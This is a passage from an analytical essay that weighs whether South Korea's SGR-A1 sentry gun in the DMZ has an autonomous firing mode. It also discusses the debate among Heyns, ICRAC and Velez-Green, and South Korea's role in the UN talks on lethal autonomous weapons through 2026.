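Christof Heyns, the United Nations' independent expert on unlawful killings, took a position between Samsung Techwin and its critics in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). He asked states to suspend some work on lethal robots while an international panel considered what to do. He wrote that nobody had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy, but he listed six weapons with some degree of autonomy. These included Samsung Techwin's robots in the DMZ, which were "currently operated by humans" but had an "automatic mode".

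Heyns thus accepted the company's account of how the gun was used and the critics' account of what it could do. His evidence for the automatic mode is thin, though. His footnote leads to a post on the website Singularity Hub from 25 July 2010, two weeks after *Stars and Stripes* reported on the army's trial. The post could easily have drawn on news coverage of the trial, which other bloggers were already garbling.

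It's also unclear whether a sentry gun in automatic mode would count as autonomous under Heyns's own definitions. He defined a lethal autonomous robot as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and the gun would do that. But he also distinguished "automatic" systems, which work in a structured and predictable environment, from "autonomous" ones, which can cope with an open and changing one. A fixed gun covering a strip of land where everyone counts as an enemy seems closer to automatic.

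Heyns's call for a pause doesn't depend on whether the SGR-A1 could fire without a human decision. He argued that governments often drop their initial intentions once a technology gives them an advantage. For example, they first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance and later armed them. A robot with an automatic mode that soldiers had not yet used would illustrate this well, but if the mode never existed, Heyns would lose only one of six examples.

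The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) had a moral objection that applies only to a gun that decides for itself. Asaro, its co-founder, told the Tribune-Review that being able to tell civilians from combatants doesn't make it appropriate for a machine to use lethal force, "even against a lawful combatant". The objection doesn't apply to a remote-controlled SGR-A1, which leaves that decision to a soldier, but it would apply to an autonomous one even though there are no civilians in the DMZ. Asaro also mentioned South Korea's "bad press" over "autonomous killer robots", but he was describing the coverage, so the remark doesn't show whether he thought the SGR-A1 was autonomous.

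George Lucas, an ethicist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, told the same newspaper that a robot sentry might be a good thing. It has no fear of being hurt, so it might be more likely than a Korean soldier to call out a warning and less likely to shoot the wrong person. An operator in a bunker could still be tired or angry, but he is also out of danger and has no need to shoot first to save himself. Lucas's argument therefore supports a remote-controlled SGR-A1 almost as well as an autonomous one.

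The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) did not mention the SGR-A1 when it wrote to South Korea's foreign minister, Kang Kyung-wha, in March 2018 about a new military AI centre. The university KAIST had opened the centre with Hanwha Systems, part of the group that had bought Samsung Techwin. The campaign asked about reports that the centre would develop fully autonomous weapons, and it quoted South Korea's own statements at the UN. If it had been confident that South Korea already had an autonomous gun on its border, it would have had good reason to mention the gun. But the letter was about new research, so the omission is only weak evidence of what the campaign believed.

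Other campaigners were less cautious. *Killer Robots and South Korea* (2020), a factsheet from Korea Peace Now, a campaign for a formal end to the Korean War, acknowledges early reports that the robot needed a human operator but adds that "various sources confirmed" it could also act autonomously. The factsheet links to the 2008 report for the US Navy, The Atlantic, the BBC, IEEE Spectrum and The Verge, which is nearly the same list as Velez-Green's and has the same weakness. The word "confirmed" also gets the order wrong, because the most important source, the 2008 report, came out two years before the *Stars and Stripes* article on remote operation, which the factsheet also links to.

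The same Korea Peace Now factsheet includes a better example, the Harpy drone. South Korea bought 100 Harpies in 1997. They patrol a set area and can find and destroy targets without human intervention. Campaigners can therefore cite the Harpy instead of the SGR-A1 to show that South Korea has owned an autonomous weapon, although the Harpy attacks radars, not people.

### The deterrence argument

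Velez-Green used the robot to argue against a total ban. ICRAC wanted to ban autonomous weapons "in all circumstances", and its chief fear was that they would make it easier for states to go to war. He replied that the SGR-A1 would make war in Korea less likely:

1. A gun that fires under human supervision reacts faster than one that waits for a human order.
2. A faster defence makes an attack more likely to fail, and leaders are less likely to start wars that they expect to lose.
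3. There are no civilians in the DMZ, so the gun would put few innocent people at risk.
4. A total ban would therefore take away a weapon that helps to keep the peace.

Most of Velez-Green's argument doesn't depend on whether the real robot had an automatic mode, because he was mainly considering what a supervised SGR-A1 *would* do. But he also called the robot a "case in point" and a "case study". If soldiers order every shot, the border is not an example of autonomous guns deterring anyone. He also cited no change in North Korea's behaviour after the 2010 trial.

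A supervised gun does react faster, but this hardly matters when one person approaches on foot. On Velez-Green's figures for the sensors and the gun, an operator has some time before the gun can usefully fire at all:

| Intruder | First seen at | Time until he is within 800 m |
|---|---|---|
| Walking at night, 1.5 m/s | 1,600 m | about 9 minutes |
| Running at night, 4 m/s | 1,600 m | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
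| Walking by day, 1.5 m/s | 3,200 m | about 27 minutes |
| Running by day, 4 m/s | 3,200 m | 10 minutes |

Hills and trees could hide the intruder until he is much closer, and the operator would then lose those minutes. Even so, a man walks only 15 metres while an operator hesitates for ten seconds.

Velez-Green was more worried about waves of attackers, or intrusions at several points at once. Suppose an operator who controls several robots needs ten seconds for each decision. Men running at four metres a second take 200 seconds to cover the last 800 metres. That is enough time for 20 decisions, so some of 30 men attacking from different directions could get through. But in an open attack, the operator can order a robot to fire on a whole group with a single decision.

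A better argument for an automatic mode is that an attacker might cut the cables. Heyns noted that states have a reason to build weapons that keep working when communications fail, and a gun that needs an operator's command cannot fire once its link to the operator is gone. But Velez-Green's safeguard against shooting the wrong people was that an operator could switch the robot off. The remote switch also needs a link, so if the link failed, someone would have to walk up to the gun while it was firing and use the switch on the machine.

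Snipers leave an operator the least time, and Velez-Green is right that a split second could matter once a sniper has started shooting. But the gun would have to detect him first, and a sniper more than 800 metres away is beyond its useful range.

It's hard to dispute that strong defences deter attacks, but it's much less clear how much an automatic mode would add. Velez-Green himself thought that a robot that waits for orders would "drastically improve" South Korea's ability to monitor the border and react, so the automatic mode's contribution is only what it adds beyond that. Against a few infiltrators it adds very little, because the operator has time to decide. Speed matters more in a full-scale invasion, but the fixed guns would not last long, and faster machine guns would hardly deter a government willing to attack an army of more than half a million. The mode would probably matter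 most in raids of intermediate size, where a few dozen men hit several posts at once and withdraw. Velez-Green mentioned hit-and-run attacks, and his case would have been stronger if he had based it on them.

Heyns shared ICRAC's fear that lethal robots would make war more likely. He argued that the fear of dying, losing relatives and having to kill restrains people from using force. If robots do the fighting, the public may stop paying attention, and the decision to use force may become largely financial or diplomatic.

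Velez-Green has a good reply for this robot, because nobody can invade a country with a stationary gun. It couldn't reach the demarcation line from the southern edge of the DMZ, about two kilometres away, though it might from a guard post farther forward. But an autonomous sentry could start a fight by accident. It could shoot a lost North Korean soldier without anyone in the South having decided to open fire, and his comrades might shoot back.

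The South Korean farming village of Daeseong-dong lies inside the DMZ, so the claim that the zone has no civilians is not quite true. Nobody would aim a sentry robot at the village, but some people do cross the zone. Velez-Green wrote only that "most" North Korean refugees go around it through China, Laos and Thailand. In October 2012, a North Korean soldier got over the fences near the east coast and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to surrender. In November 2017, another soldier, Oh Chong-song, ran across the border at Panmunjom while North Korean soldiers shot at him.

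Both men were soldiers, so a robot programmed to treat everyone in the DMZ as an enemy combatant would have classified them correctly. Shooting them would still have been wrong, because the laws of war protect a soldier who surrenders. The safety of defectors therefore depends on whether the robot can recognize surrender, much more than on whether civilians enter the zone.

Velez-Green said that the gun could recognize a surrender, and a photograph captioned by Human Rights Watch, with a 2007 copyright date, shows it in a test with a surrendering soldier. But a soldier in a test knows which gesture to make, while a real defector may have no weapon to drop or may need his hands to climb a fence. Heyns doubted that robots could easily tell whether a soldier was surrendering, or was wounded and out of the fight. A human operator might also get this wrong, but he can talk to the person over the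 loudspeaker or send a patrol, and he may have nine minutes to do so if the person approaches on foot at night.

A ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't affect the SGR-A1 if a soldier must order every shot. If the gun has an automatic mode, South Korea would lose some speed against raids and the ability to keep firing after an attacker cuts the gun's link to its operator.

Velez-Green preferred regulation to a ban. He proposed that states limit defensive robots to fixed weapons with a short range and agree on how to verify that everyone uses them properly. Inspectors could easily check that a gun is bolted down, but would find it much harder to check whether it needs an order to fire, because this may depend on a software setting. For almost twenty years, outsiders have been unable to settle whether the SGR-A1 needs such an order.

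### South Korea in the UN talks

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. According to a 2020 Human Rights Watch survey, South Korea supported opening these talks in 2013 and attended every meeting from 2014 to 2019. In 2015 its delegation was "wary of fully autonomous weapons systems that remove meaningful human control", because of possible malfunctions, gaps in accountability and ethical concerns. In 2018 it called negotiations on a treaty "premature". In March 2019 it told other governments that South Korea had no lethal autonomous weapon systems and didn't intend to develop or acquire any.

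Taken at face value, the 2019 statement also covers the SGR-A1, but whether it does depends on how South Korea defines a lethal autonomous weapon system. If South Korea still had its Harpy drones in 2019, its definition must have excluded them, perhaps because they attack radars. A definition could also exclude a fixed gun with an off switch. The statement's exact wording would help, but the survey's source is a tweet from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

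South Korea's later papers are mostly about procedure. The Republic of Korea (2024) described an informal UN meeting planned for 2025 as a contribution to the work of the CCW's expert group. The Republic of Korea's *Working paper* (2025) called that group "the most appropriate forum" and warned against "hastily reaching a one-sided conclusion". It didn't name any weapon. South Korea was not among the 39 CCW parties that backed Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025).

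The dispute over the SGR-A1 would matter legally if states ever turned the expert group's draft into a treaty. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technology that together "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This description covers an SGR-A1 that fires unless somebody stops it, but not one that waits for an operator's order before each engagement. An SGR-A1 with an automatic mode that the army has locked is harder to classify because of the word "can". The states had agreed on this wording only provisionally.

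Support for a treaty grew during 2026. At the expert group's session in March, the number of states that wanted to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). A United Nations transcript records that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. In November the convention's parties met in Geneva for a review conference. Halfway through it, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

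The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil and six other countries had proposed starting negotiations. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The result is close to what South Korea had asked for a year earlier, which was more discussion and no early conclusion.

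### How writers cite the robot now

Campaigners now talk mostly about drones. The activists in the ABC News report pointed to armed drones that can strike targets independently and are already present in a few conflict zones. Human Rights Watch's topic page *杀手机器人* ("Killer Robots"), still online in 2026, includes South Korea among the countries developing and deploying "precursors", but its example is armed drones.

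*Republic of Korea*, an anonymous, undated profile that was online in 2026, describes the SGR-A1 as one of the world's first operational lethal autonomous weapons. According to the profile, the robot has stood along the DMZ since about 2010 and has a "fully automatic mode" in which it can kill without an operator's approval. That phrase closely resembles the wording of the 2008 report for the US Navy.

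The profile adds that South Korea has declined to confirm its "exact autonomous engagement protocols", a phrase that implies such protocols exist. If this refers to Lieutenant Colonel Kang's 2013 remarks to the Tribune-Review, it misrepresents them, because Kang kept other details confidential but said that a soldier decides whether to fire.
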